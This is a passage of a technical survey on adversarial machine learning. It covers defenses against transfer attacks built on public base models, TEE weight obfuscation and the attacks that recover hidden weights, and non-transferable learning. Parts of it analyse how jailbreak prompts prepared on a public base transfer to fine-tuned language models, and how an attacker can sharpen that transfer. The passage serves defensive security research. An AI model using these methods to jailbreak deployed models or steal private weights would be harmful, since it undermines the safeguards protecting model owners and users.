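Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that this restriction is general. Apart from rare special cases, scaling queries and keys preserves the output only if both dimensions in each rotary pair get the same scale. A single scale for a whole head also preserves it, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out. The restriction doesn't apply to values and the output matrix, because rotary embeddings don't rotate them.

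In Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-7b, several query heads share one key head to save memory, which further restricts the transformations the owner can use. The owner can't multiply one of these query heads by 2 and another by 5, because they would have to divide the shared key head by 2 to offset the first change and by 5 to offset the second. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that all the query heads in such a group must use the same transformation. The same restriction applies to the value heads, which the query heads also share.

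The permutation needs an adjustment too, though a simpler one. MLPs in Llama and similar models contain an extra matrix that controls how much of each hidden unit passes through. The owner has to reorder its rows the same way as those of W₁.

Tan and colleagues don't mention these conditions, though their code may meet all of them. Wei and colleagues applied PaRaMS to Llama2, which uses rotary embeddings, but their proof that the method preserves outputs also omits these embeddings. If either team drew a separate random scale for every query dimension, the transformation changed the model's behavior.

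For PGP-Guard, this would mean the owner damaged the base before fine-tuning it. Training might then repair most of the damage on ordinary tasks but leave the model's responses to jailbreak prompts altered. The similar test losses for Llama2-7b make severe damage unlikely, but don't rule out this explanation. Comparing the base's outputs on a few prompts before and after the transformation would be enough to check.

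### Attacks with guessed keys

Tan and colleagues also tested a defense-aware attacker, who applies a random key to the public base, fine-tunes the result, and uses it as a surrogate. They repeated this ten times for each of three bases and recorded the highest success rate for each tuning dataset. The mean of those maxima was 29.9%. Averaging over the five datasets gives:

| Base | Attack from the public base | Best of ten guessed keys |
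|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-7b | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen-7b | 26.6% | 30.8% |

The guessed keys did slightly better for all three bases, but this comparison favors them because it uses the best of ten attempts. With 100 prompts and a true success rate of 25%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the best of ten independent trials would be 6 or 7 points above the average. Repeated trials on the same harmful requests would probably vary less, but a gain of 4 or 5 points could still be due to chance.

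(The figures also leave some doubt about how Tan and colleagues calculated them. One maximum is 22.3%, which isn't possible for a single trial with 100 prompts. They must have used a different number of prompts or averaged several results.)

Each trial took about 12 GPU-hours, which Tan and colleagues cite as evidence that the defense is hard to bypass. But ten trials would take about 120 GPU-hours, or 15 hours on a machine with eight graphics cards like the one they used for fine-tuning. A serious attacker could manage that, especially since they could reuse the same surrogates against every model that other owners tune from that base.

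The test's more important weakness is that it treats each guess separately, as if the attacker were trying to find the right key. The derivation suggests there is no right key to find, because the permutations don't matter and the scales only change how quickly different weights learn. A better attacker would train several surrogates with different scales and look for jailbreaks that work on all of them, just as averaging over several guessed keys worked better than a single guess against shuffled images.

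Results from undefended language models suggest that optimizing the attack across several surrogates would help here too. When Tan and colleagues guided PGP with three tuned surrogates instead of one, its success rate against an Alpaca-tuned Llama2-7b rose from 59% to 67%. They don't report an attack optimized across several surrogates trained with PGP-Guard.

### Separating the possible explanations

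Tan and colleagues always tested permutation and scaling together. If the transformation preserves outputs, the derivation makes definite predictions about what would happen if someone separated them:

| Starting weights | Learning rates | Predicted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted only | Ordinary | Same as ordinary fine-tuning |
| Scaled only | Ordinary | Same as PGP-Guard |
| Permuted and scaled | Adjusted to cancel the scaling | Same as ordinary fine-tuning |
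| Original base | Adjusted to imitate the scaling | Same as PGP-Guard |

The simplest test uses permutation alone. If permutation lowered transfer by much more than the difference between two ordinary training runs, either the derivation or the implementation would be wrong. If only scaling lowered transfer, the owner could look for learning rates that give the same protection without a key, and could measure their effect on accuracy directly.

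None of these tests would show whether PGP-Guard makes a model more robust or only makes its base a worse surrogate. The published results hint that it makes the model more robust. On undefended models tuned with Alpaca, many attacks from an unrelated base succeeded more than 60% of the time. Attacks from Llama2-13b, a poor surrogate for models tuned from other bases, still succeeded about 37% of the time on average. With PGP-Guard, attacks from a model's own base succeeded only 16.4% to 33.8% of the time.

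If the defense had only removed the connection between the two models, attacks built on the base should have succeeded about as often as attacks built on an unrelated model. They succeeded less often, which suggests that the defended models respond differently to jailbreaks in general. The defended models may refuse more often, which would be better for the owner than just removing the connection. They may also give vague or broken answers to unusual prompts, which the judge would count as failed attacks.

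To find out, someone would have to attack the defended models twice, once using unrelated base models and once using the defended models' own weights, and then read a sample of the answers. Tan and colleagues report neither attack on PGP-Guard. The experiments would not take much compute, since fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model took them about 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

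## Hiding weights on a device when the base model is public

PGP-Guard requires the owner to keep the tuned weights private, but the owner can't do that when the model runs on a customer's phone or computer. Owners who distribute models this way often scramble the weights and keep the key in a small secure part of the processor. If the model comes from a public base, an attacker can use the base as a template to unscramble the weights, as Guo and colleagues did with the model-merging defenses, and gain white-box access.

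### What a secure processor can run

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone, is a part of a processor that hides its code and data even from the device's operating system. The studies below assume that the TEE is secure and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

The safest design would run the whole model inside the TEE, but this is rarely practical. Secure memory on small devices is often limited to 128 MB, while a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB at two bytes per weight. Most TEEs also can't use the graphics card securely. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) put the slowdown from running the whole model in a TEE at up to 50 times. Newer hardware from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia is starting to ease these limits. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed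 Noise* (2026) reports that its use is still held back by limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to protect language models on phones with TrustZone. Keeping the weights in secure memory there makes the model faster but takes up scarce space.

Most designs therefore split the work. The graphics card does the large matrix multiplications, and the TEE does the lighter steps between them. For each layer with weights W:

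1. The owner transforms W into W̃ and gives W̃ to the graphics card. The key stays in the TEE.
2. The TEE sends the layer's input x to the graphics card, usually disguised with random numbers.
3. The graphics card multiplies the input by W̃ and returns the result.
4. The TEE uses the key to turn the result into Wx.

The last step has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do everything. This limits how thoroughly an owner can scramble the weights.

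### Shielding only part of the model

Some designs put the parts that seem most sensitive in the TEE and leave the rest exposed and unscrambled. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five types and attacked one of each. The attacker downloaded the public base and replaced as many of its weights as possible with the exposed private ones, keeping the public weights in place of those hidden in the TEE. The attacker then trained this hybrid on the private model's answers to a small number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples.

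The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of stolen copies of ResNet18, an image network. The last column averages over twelve combinations of network and task, and compares the stolen copies with those made by an attacker who has only the base model and the queries.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy | Average relative to no exposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28× |
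| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled | 92.61% | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers, with the rest scrambled | 91.58% | 4.28× |
| TEESlice | All privately trained weights | 31.40% | 1.23× |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 19.88% | 1.00× |

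ShadowNet, the only design that scrambled every exposed layer, did no better on average than having no protection. The attacker used the base to work out the scrambling and recovered 95% of the weights. (The ratios in the last column depend on the small number of queries. An attacker who could ask more questions would do better without any exposed weights, and the ratios would shrink.)

Moving more layers into the TEE would help, but the four designs with an adjustable share would have needed to run 82% to 95% of the computation there, on average, to reduce theft to the level of a fully shielded model. The share needed also varied unpredictably between tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to owners training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide, by which time private information has spread through all the weights.

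TEESlice decides which weights to hide before training, whereas the defenses it replaces decide afterward. The owner keeps the public base unchanged and trains small extra modules, called slices, that connect its layers. During training, the owner repeatedly removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the ordinary model's. The slices and the nonlinear steps run in the device's trusted execution environment (TEE), and the graphics card handles only public weights. To hide the data passing between the two, the TEE adds a random vector r to each input and later subtracts the base layer's precomputed response to r.

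TEESlice put about 5% of the computation in the TEE. On a desktop computer with SGX, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 processed 63.8 images per second with TEESlice, compared with 7.7 entirely inside the TEE and 288.6 with no protection. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained accuracy because TEESlice replaced it with a larger network. But ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, so the paper's claim of "no accuracy loss" is too strong.

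The same idea suits LoRA, because the base matrix is already public and only the small added matrices are private. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that keeping every LoRA module in the TEE causes long delays, because data has to keep crossing between the TEE and the rest of the device. They shield only the modules that seem most useful to a thief, which leaves some private weights exposed again.

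These designs protect the private weights, but they don't make the model less vulnerable to attacks built on its public base, and they may make it more so. A TEESlice model contains the base's layers unchanged, and in the tests of ordinary fine-tuning, frozen layers and LoRA made transfer attacks easier. Even if no one can steal the private slices, the model could still be vulnerable to attack images prepared on the base.

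### Matching scrambled rows to the base

Other designs put all the large matrices on the graphics card but reorder and rescale their rows. Here, each row of W holds the incoming weights of one output unit. The owner multiplies each row by a secret number and puts the rows in a secret order. To undo this, the TEE only has to divide each output by its number and put the outputs back in order.

An attacker can work out where each row of weights belongs by comparing its direction with the directions of the rows in the public base model. Scaling changes a row's length and reordering changes its position, but neither changes its direction, and fine-tuning turns it only slightly. Matching the rows would be hard without the base model.

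Suppose each row has 4,096 entries. The cosine similarity of two unrelated random rows is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size. Even the best of 4,095 wrong candidates would usually reach only about 0.06. Now suppose fine-tuning adds a change one-seventh as long as the original row and at right angles to it. The similarity between the old row and the new one is

1 / √(1 + 1/49) ≈ 0.99

If the owner multiplies the new row by 5 and moves it from position 12 to position 3,000, its similarity to row 12 of the base is still 0.99. An attacker who compares it with every row of the base can identify row 12 as the match, because no other row has a similarity above about 0.06. The released row is 5.05 times as long as the base's row, so the attacker also learns the secret scale to within about 1%.

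There are more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ ways to order 4,096 rows, but the attacker needs only about 17 million comparisons to find the right order, one for each pairing of a row on the device with a row of the public model.

Real models are even easier to match than this example suggests. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found an average similarity of 0.9994 between fine-tuned weight vectors and the base vectors they came from. The next most similar base vector averaged 0.20, and a random one 0.005. (Their vectors are columns because they write the matrix the other way round.)

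The ArrowMatch attack matches each scrambled vector to its counterpart in the base model, restores its approximate length, and trains the resulting model on a small labeled set, less than 1% of the original training data. The tests covered five designs (SOTER, ShadowNet, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and Tempo) and used BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and a vision transformer. ArrowMatch returned at least 99.98% of the vectors to their correct positions, and their final lengths were within 2% of the true ones on average.

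For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the stolen copies reached 86.8% to 89.9% accuracy, depending on the design. An attacker with the unscrambled weights reached 92.8%, and an attacker with only the public base model and the labeled data reached 44.1%. The attack also worked on models tuned with LoRA.

These designs looked safe in earlier evaluations because the attacker trained directly on the scrambled weights. On the same CIFAR-100 task, that attack reached at most 5.4% accuracy, far less than ignoring the scrambled weights and starting from the public base model.

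TSQP trains the private model with a penalty for weights similar to the base model's, much as neuron-distance training penalizes similar activations. The penalty made the stolen copies only slightly worse, because a stronger one would have reduced the private model's accuracy too much.

### Hiding the direction costs computation

To hide a row's direction, an owner has to add something to the row or mix it with other rows. Adding an independent random number to every weight would work well if the numbers were large enough. But the TEE would then have to multiply the input by the whole matrix of random numbers to remove their effect, which takes as much computation as the original layer.

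The table lists how many multiplications the TEE needs to undo each transformation for one input to a 4,096-by-4,096 layer. Computing the layer itself takes 16.8 million multiplications.

| Transformation | Multiplications in the TEE | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering rows | 0 | Every row's direction |
| Scaling rows | 4,096 | Every row's direction |
| Changing a random 1% of weights | about 168,000 | The other 99% of weights |
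| Adding multiples of one secret vector | 8,192 | Everything outside one direction |
| Adding combinations of r secret vectors | 8,192 × r | Everything outside r directions |
| Adding a random number to every weight | 16.8 million | Almost nothing |

Wang and colleagues' own defense, ArrowCloak, uses a single secret vector v, which is a combination of all the rows. It replaces each row w with pw + qv, where p and q are secret numbers that differ between rows, and then reorders the rows. The TEE has to calculate only one extra product, v · x, and subtract the right multiple of it from each output.

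With this defense, ArrowMatch's stolen copies were only 1.10 times as accurate as copies made without any exposed weights, compared with 1.65 times under the best earlier design for each task. Because the TEE removes the mask exactly, the defense shouldn't change the private model's accuracy. On an SGX machine, the larger GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds per input with the defense, compared with 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds with the same split but no scrambling.

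### How attackers removed the mask

ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same secret vector to every row, so an attacker who finds that vector can remove it. Suppose two rows of the base are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), fine-tuning has barely changed them, and the secret vector is (0, 0, 1). The owner adds 10 times the vector to the first row and subtracts 6 times the vector from the second, giving (3, 0, 11) and (0, 2, −5). The first row's cosine similarity to its original is now 0.55. But if the attacker ignores the third coordinate, the two rows are (3, 0) and (0, 2) in both matrices.

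*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes ArrowRevelio, an attack that uses this weakness. The attacker uses a standard matrix factorization to find the secret direction, which is the one along which the released rows vary most. The attacker then removes that direction from both the released weights and the base weights, matches the rows by cosine similarity, and estimates each row's scale and share of the mask.

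On six fine-tuned models, ArrowRevelio matched 99.92% to 100% of the vectors without queries or training data. Its copy of a BERT model that classifies film reviews gave the same answer as the original 99.54% of the time, and the whole attack took under 12 seconds. The copy keeps nearly all of what fine-tuning added, because the attacker uses the base only to work out the transformation and then reverses it on the released weights.

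Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the weights protected by ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors, a cryptographic problem that involves solving equations with small random errors in them. They rewrote their scheme to look like this problem, but the proof has to go in the other direction, by showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also built a model whose fine-tuning changes had the random distribution that the argument requires, and the attack still matched 99.91% of its vectors.

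More secret vectors make the attack less useful, but the TEE's workload rises quickly. With 256 vectors in BERT's 768-dimensional layers, the copy agreed with the original 74.43% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, about what guessing would give on a two-class task, but removing the masks took as much arithmetic in the TEE as running all the protected matrix multiplications there.

In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) also used masks made from a few secret vectors. They reported a slowdown of 1.49 times, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE, and reported that stolen copies were no better than those made without exposed weights. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) then broke LoRO, ArrowCloak and three other designs with one attack, Collapse. They also broke a combination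 of all the methods these designs use.

Collapse takes advantage of the regular key changes that many designs use to stop an attacker from studying one scrambled version for long. Each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights under a different mask. With four views, the attacker can separate the masks from what stays the same, then match the result to the base model and train briefly on less than 1% of the task data. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the resulting copies were 90% to 91% accurate against every design, compared with 91.1% for attackers who had the unscrambled weights and 62.5% for those who had only the base model.

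Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the weights instead. Combining rows in pairs isn't enough. If a released row is the sum of two unrelated rows of equal length, its similarity to each is about 0.71, still well above 0.06. Their design therefore mixes both rows and columns and adds masks. Undoing the mixing takes only about 16,000 multiplications in the 4,096-by-4,096 example. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

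Collapse did no better on average against this design than an attacker who ignored the released weights, but Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the new defense. On one BERT task, the copy's accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 45.8% for starting from the base, so the attack was evidently being misled. An adapted attack could start from the fact that, without the masks, the released matrix is W̃ = AWB, where A, B and their inverses are mostly zeros. Since W is close to the base's matrix W₀,

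A⁻¹W̃ ≈ W₀B

The attacker knows W̃ and W₀ and could search for two matrices, mostly zeros, that satisfy the equation. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is too early to call the design secure. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) proposes another scheme and describes the existing ones as either secure but slow or efficient but insecure.

### From stolen weights to white-box attacks

Most of these studies measure how well a stolen copy performs the private model's task, because they mainly focus on protecting the owner's investment. But a good copy is also an excellent surrogate for preparing attacks on the private model. With the recovered weights, a transfer attack becomes nearly a white-box attack, which the attacker can prepare without querying the private model. Zhang and colleagues also measured the success of attacks made with their stolen copies, and report that it followed the same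 pattern as the copies' accuracy.

Weight extraction is the worst outcome for a model that relies on decoupling, such as one trained with PubDef or on shuffled images. An owner who expects customers to extract the weights should therefore test the model against attackers who have them.

A model trained from random weights might be much harder to unscramble. When Liu and colleagues tried to match a scrambled GPT-2 model to an independently pretrained one with the same architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the vectors correctly, no better than chance. Starting from random weights, as Renofeation does, would remove the template but make the model less accurate.

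## Non-transferable learning and whether it blocks attacks from the base

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a model to work on one kind of data and fail on another, so that people can't use it for purposes the owner hasn't authorized. The "transfer" in its name means carrying an ability over from one kind of data to another. Nothing in the training objective stops adversarial inputs from transferring between models.

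### Training a model to fail on other data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to prevent its use with teenagers. The data on which the model should work is the authorized domain, and the data on which it should fail is the blocked domain. The loss is

L = L_S − min(1, 0.1 · L_A · L_dis), where L_dis = min(1, 0.1 · MMD)

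L_S and L_A are the classification losses on the authorized and blocked domains. Subtracting the second term rewards errors on blocked data, and the limit of 1 keeps that reward from dominating the training. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart the two domains' features lie:

MMD = avg k(z_S, z_S′) − 2 · avg k(z_S, z_A) + avg k(z_A, z_A′), where k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²)

Here z_S and z_A are the features of authorized and blocked images, and k falls from 1 for identical features toward 0 for distant ones. If all the authorized images shared one set of features, and all the blocked images shared another at a distance d from it, MMD would be 2 − 2·exp(−d²). That is 0 when d is 0, 1.26 when d is 1 and 1.96 when d is 2.

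Without the MMD term, training might change only the final classifier and leave the features of the two domains similar. Anyone with a few labeled images from the blocked domain could then retrain the classifier and recover the lost accuracy.

In one test, the authorized domain was MNIST-M, which contains handwritten digits on varied backgrounds, and the blocked domain was the same kind of digits on plain backgrounds. Compared with ordinary training, NTL reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 89.2% on the authorized domain and from 97.0% to 11.7% on the blocked domain, where guessing would give about 10%. Across 20 pairs of digit datasets, models lost about 1% to 2% of their accuracy on authorized data and about 80% on blocked data.

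An owner who doesn't know what data to block can generate altered versions of the authorized images and block those. This was less reliable. One model authorized for synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of plain handwritten digits correctly, down from 60.4%.

### Stopping others from fine-tuning a base

The publisher of a base may want to stop people from fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, such as inferring sensitive information from photographs. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, call this non-fine-tunable learning. Their method alternates between two kinds of training:

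1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 50 steps on the restricted task, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.
2. Add up the copy's errors after each step, and adjust the original model so that future copies will do worse.
3. Train the original model on its own task to keep it accurate there, then repeat the whole cycle, 800 times in all.

Maximizing the usual loss in step 2 makes training unstable, because the gradient grows as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues instead minimize −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the right class. The gradient of this loss shrinks to zero as p does.

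The defender pretrained a model on ten easy ImageNet classes and restricted its use on CIFAR-10. An adversary then fine-tuned all the weights for 20 epochs on the half of CIFAR-10's training images that the defender had not used.

| Starting point | Accuracy on the original task | CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | 62.7% |
| Ordinary base | 99.6% | 84.8% |
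| NTL base | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON base | 96.2% | 15.2% |

NTL gave no protection here, while an adversary starting from the SOPHON base would have done better to start from nothing.

### Restoring the blocked ability

Ordinary fine-tuning on authorized images doesn't undo NTL, even with 30% of the authorized training data. Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, undid it with 10%. They noticed that NTL models also fail on noisy versions of authorized images, so an attacker can use those in place of blocked data. Their attack, TransNTL, tries several kinds of noise and blur on the authorized images and finds the one that changes the model's predictions most. It then trains the model to give the altered images the same predictions as the originals. The training also favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

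The table gives accuracy on blocked data before and after the attack. CUTI, a later version of NTL, also blocks images from the blocked domain that have been restyled to look like authorized data.

| Authorized → blocked | Ordinary model | NTL, before | NTL, after | CUTI, before | CUTI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL10 | 68.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 9.9% | 62.3% |
| STL10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1% | 60.3% | 10.2% | 65.2% |
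| MNIST → other digits | 47.5% | 12.2% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 48.4% |
| VisDA training → validation images | 34.0% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 31.2% |

Accuracy on authorized data fell by less than 5 points in every case. As a repair, Hong, Shen and Liu propose training the model from the start to treat altered authorized images like the originals. With this repair, CUTI's accuracy on STL10 stayed at 10.0% under TransNTL, but its accuracy on the VisDA validation images still rose from 7.0% to 23.6%.

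*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five methods under 15 attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL10. Each attack used data equal to 10% of the training set. The paper reports accuracy on blocked data under the most effective attack of each kind. An ordinary model scored 65.7%.

| Method | Before | Authorized data | Labeled blocked data | Unlabeled blocked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
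| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

An attacker with labeled blocked data could ignore the labels and get 63.8% on CUTI, so the 15.9% after fine-tuning doesn't show that CUTI resists this attacker. The fine-tuning settings were probably poor, since fine-tuning also cut CUTI's accuracy on authorized data from 85.1% to 13.3%. Learning rates matter a great deal in such tests. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that earlier defenses against retraining language models all failed under standard fine-tuning once the attacker varied the learning rate.

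SOPHON's 72.9% in the benchmark is hard to reconcile with the 15.2% that Deng and colleagues reported. The benchmark may have tested an undertrained version, because it trained every method for at most 50 epochs and SOPHON needs unusually long training. Before any attack, the benchmark's SOPHON model also had only 69.5% accuracy on authorized data, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model. The type of network doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Deng and colleagues' worst result was 18.0%, on a network from the same family as the benchmark's.

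Some attacks don't change the protected model. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) describes an attack that alters blocked images so that the model treats them as authorized. With 1% of the authorized samples, the attack raised accuracy on blocked data by up to 55.7 points.

An attacker can also train a copy of an NTL model. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, distilled one using only authorized CIFAR-10 images. The copy scored 58.1% on the blocked STL10 images, where the original scored 10.4%, because the copy's training didn't include the original's outputs on those images.

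### Why attacks on authorized inputs still get through

The three aims are easy to confuse because each one prevents some kind of transfer.

| | NTL | SOPHON | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The model's owner | The base's publisher | The fine-tuned model's owner |
| What should not transfer | Accuracy, from authorized to blocked data | The base's usefulness, to a restricted task | Attacks, from the base to the fine-tuned model |
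| Who the attacker is | Someone using the model on blocked data | Someone fine-tuning the base | Someone altering authorized inputs |
| What the attacker wants | Right answers | Right answers after fine-tuning | Wrong answers |

SOPHON doesn't help the owner of a private model, because the attacker already has the public base and the owner can't change it. If a publisher released a base trained with SOPHON, anyone could still fine-tune it for permitted tasks, and attackers would have the same base to work from.

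NTL at least changes the private model, but a model can satisfy its objective without becoming any harder to attack. For example, an ordinary fine-tuned model can be combined with a gate that classifies each image's domain. If the gate classifies the image as authorized, the combined model outputs the ordinary model's prediction. Otherwise, it always outputs the same class. With an accurate gate, this model meets NTL's requirements. It can also satisfy the MMD term by including the gate's output, multiplied by a large number, among its features.

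Suppose an attacker perturbs an authorized image so that the ordinary model misclassifies it. If the gate stays open, the combined model makes the same mistake. If the perturbation closes the gate, the combined model outputs its fixed class, which is usually also wrong. The gate corrects almost none of these mistakes, and it may cause new ones on attacked images that the ordinary model would have classified correctly.

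Real NTL training has no separate gate, so it could raise or lower transfer by accident. The toy base with weights (2, 2, 1, 1) gives the authorized input (1, 1, 0, 0) a score of 4. If the blocked input is (1, 1, −1, −1), it scores 2, so the base classifies it correctly too. Changing the weights to (2, 2, 3, 3) lowers the blocked score to −2 and leaves the authorized score at 4. But the attack built on the base now lowers the authorized score to 4 − 10e, so it succeeds once e exceeds 0.4, compared with 0.67 on the base.

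If the blocked input is (1, 1, 1, 1) instead, the weights (2, 2, −3, −3) make the model fail on it, and the base's attack raises the authorized score to 4 + 2e. The effect of the base's attack therefore depends on where the blocked data lies, but a white-box attack lowers the score to 4 − 10e in both cases.

No published test seems to have attacked an NTL or SOPHON model with adversarial inputs built on its public base, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Wang, Xu and colleagues started all their networks from public ImageNet weights. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from such weights inherit features that small input changes can alter (*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, 2021). The NTL loss doesn't penalize these features on authorized data.

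Hong, Chen and colleagues ran white-box attacks on NTL models. Small perturbations easily changed the predicted labels of authorized images but mostly failed to change those of blocked images. The models were therefore more robust on images the owner wanted them to misclassify than on images they were meant to classify correctly.

Random noise can lower the accuracy of these models more than that of ordinary ones. In tests by Hong, Shen and Liu, an ordinary digit classifier was 95.6% accurate on authorized images with fairly heavy noise, compared with 66.1% for an NTL model and 9.1% for a CUTI model. With a fifth as much noise, all three scored above 98%.

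Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, found that attacks tend to transfer better between models when knowledge does too. This finding doesn't help the owner of a fine-tuned model, who chose the base because its knowledge transfers to the new task. NTL blocks transfer to a different dataset but leaves the transfer from the base to the new task in place.

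NTL might still hinder an attacker who has no suitable images and tries to build a surrogate from synthetic ones. Hong, Chen and colleagues found that image generators used for copying drift toward the blocked domain. One CIFAR-10 model had 92.7% accuracy, but copies of it reached only 9.9% to 42.7%, depending on the copying method. Discarding synthetic images whose labels did not change under an adversarial attack raised the copies' accuracy to between 53.6% and 63.0%. These copying methods had access to the model's weights, so the figures don't directly measure what an attacker could do with queries alone. They also don't apply to an attacker who uses the public base as the surrogate.

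### Treating attacked images as the blocked domain

An owner might try to adapt NTL by building attacks on the public base and using the altered images as the blocked domain. With the loss unchanged, this would train the model to misclassify attacked images, which is what the attacker wants. The owner would have to reverse the signs:

minimize L_S + L_A + λ · MMD

The first two terms amount to training on attacks built on the base, as PubDef does with its public source models. The third makes the features of clean and attacked images more similar. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) uses this idea to help adversarial training with one attack method protect against others. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trains a second network to tell clean features from attacked ones and trains the classifier to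 make them indistinguishable.

Another option is to keep the features apart and use the difference to detect attacks, sending attacked images to an extra class called "tampered". Hong, Chen and colleagues already use a version of NTL that sends blocked images to a chosen class, and small perturbations rarely move them out of it. But an attacker would start from a clean image, whose label changes easily, and could search for a perturbation that reaches another ordinary class without entering the "tampered" one. Judging by the disguises in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, the attacker may need only a small sample of authorized images to learn what the model accepts.

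Such a detector could also reject many harmless images, since NTL models tend to treat noisy authorized images as blocked. Hong, Shen and Liu propose a fix that would reduce these false alarms, but it trains the model to treat altered images like the originals, and they list adversarial noise among the alterations. This resembles adversarial training and would make small changes harder to detect.

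## What attackers regain when they know the defense

An attacker who knows which defense an owner used can build a surrogate with the same defense. Two studies from late 2025 measured how much more damage attacks do when they are built on such a surrogate instead of an ordinary one. Neither study included models tuned from a shared base, but both are relevant to how owners should test decoupled models and how much they can rely on keeping a defense secret.

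### Defended surrogates against defended targets

Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 working image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, and the surrogates included the least robust, the median and the most robust of these defended models. The nine attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

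Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 image networks and compared each with its ordinary version. For the transfer tests, they used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with changes of up to 16/255.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the targets lost on average. For the first study, the defended surrogate is the median one.

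| Surrogate → target | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 71.4 | 33.2 | 45.4 |
| Defended → ordinary | 20.9 | 8.2 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary → defended | 2.5 | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Defended → defended | 9.0 | 4.2 | 51.2 |

(Awad and colleagues report the accuracy that remained. The last column subtracts it from the targets' average clean accuracy, which was 78.3% for ordinary models and 64.3% for defended ones.)

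Attacks built on defended surrogates did 2.5 to 3.5 times as much damage to defended targets as attacks built on ordinary surrogates. The first study's averages include some attacks that barely work on defended models. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from ordinary surrogates lowered defended targets' accuracy by 4.61 points, while the most damaging attack from the median defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks used only ordinary surrogates and so greatly underestimated the threat to defended models.

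Awad and colleagues call attacks between adversarially trained models the strongest of the four pairings because they left the lowest accuracy, 13.16%. But these targets also started with lower accuracy on clean inputs, and attacks from a defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended and undefended targets by about the same number of points. The perturbations were also eight times as large as those the defended targets had trained on, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training fails against the attacks it is meant to stop.

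In the first study, attacks built on defended surrogates did much less damage to ordinary targets than attacks built on ordinary surrogates, but in the second study they did slightly more.

### Why a robust surrogate can transfer better

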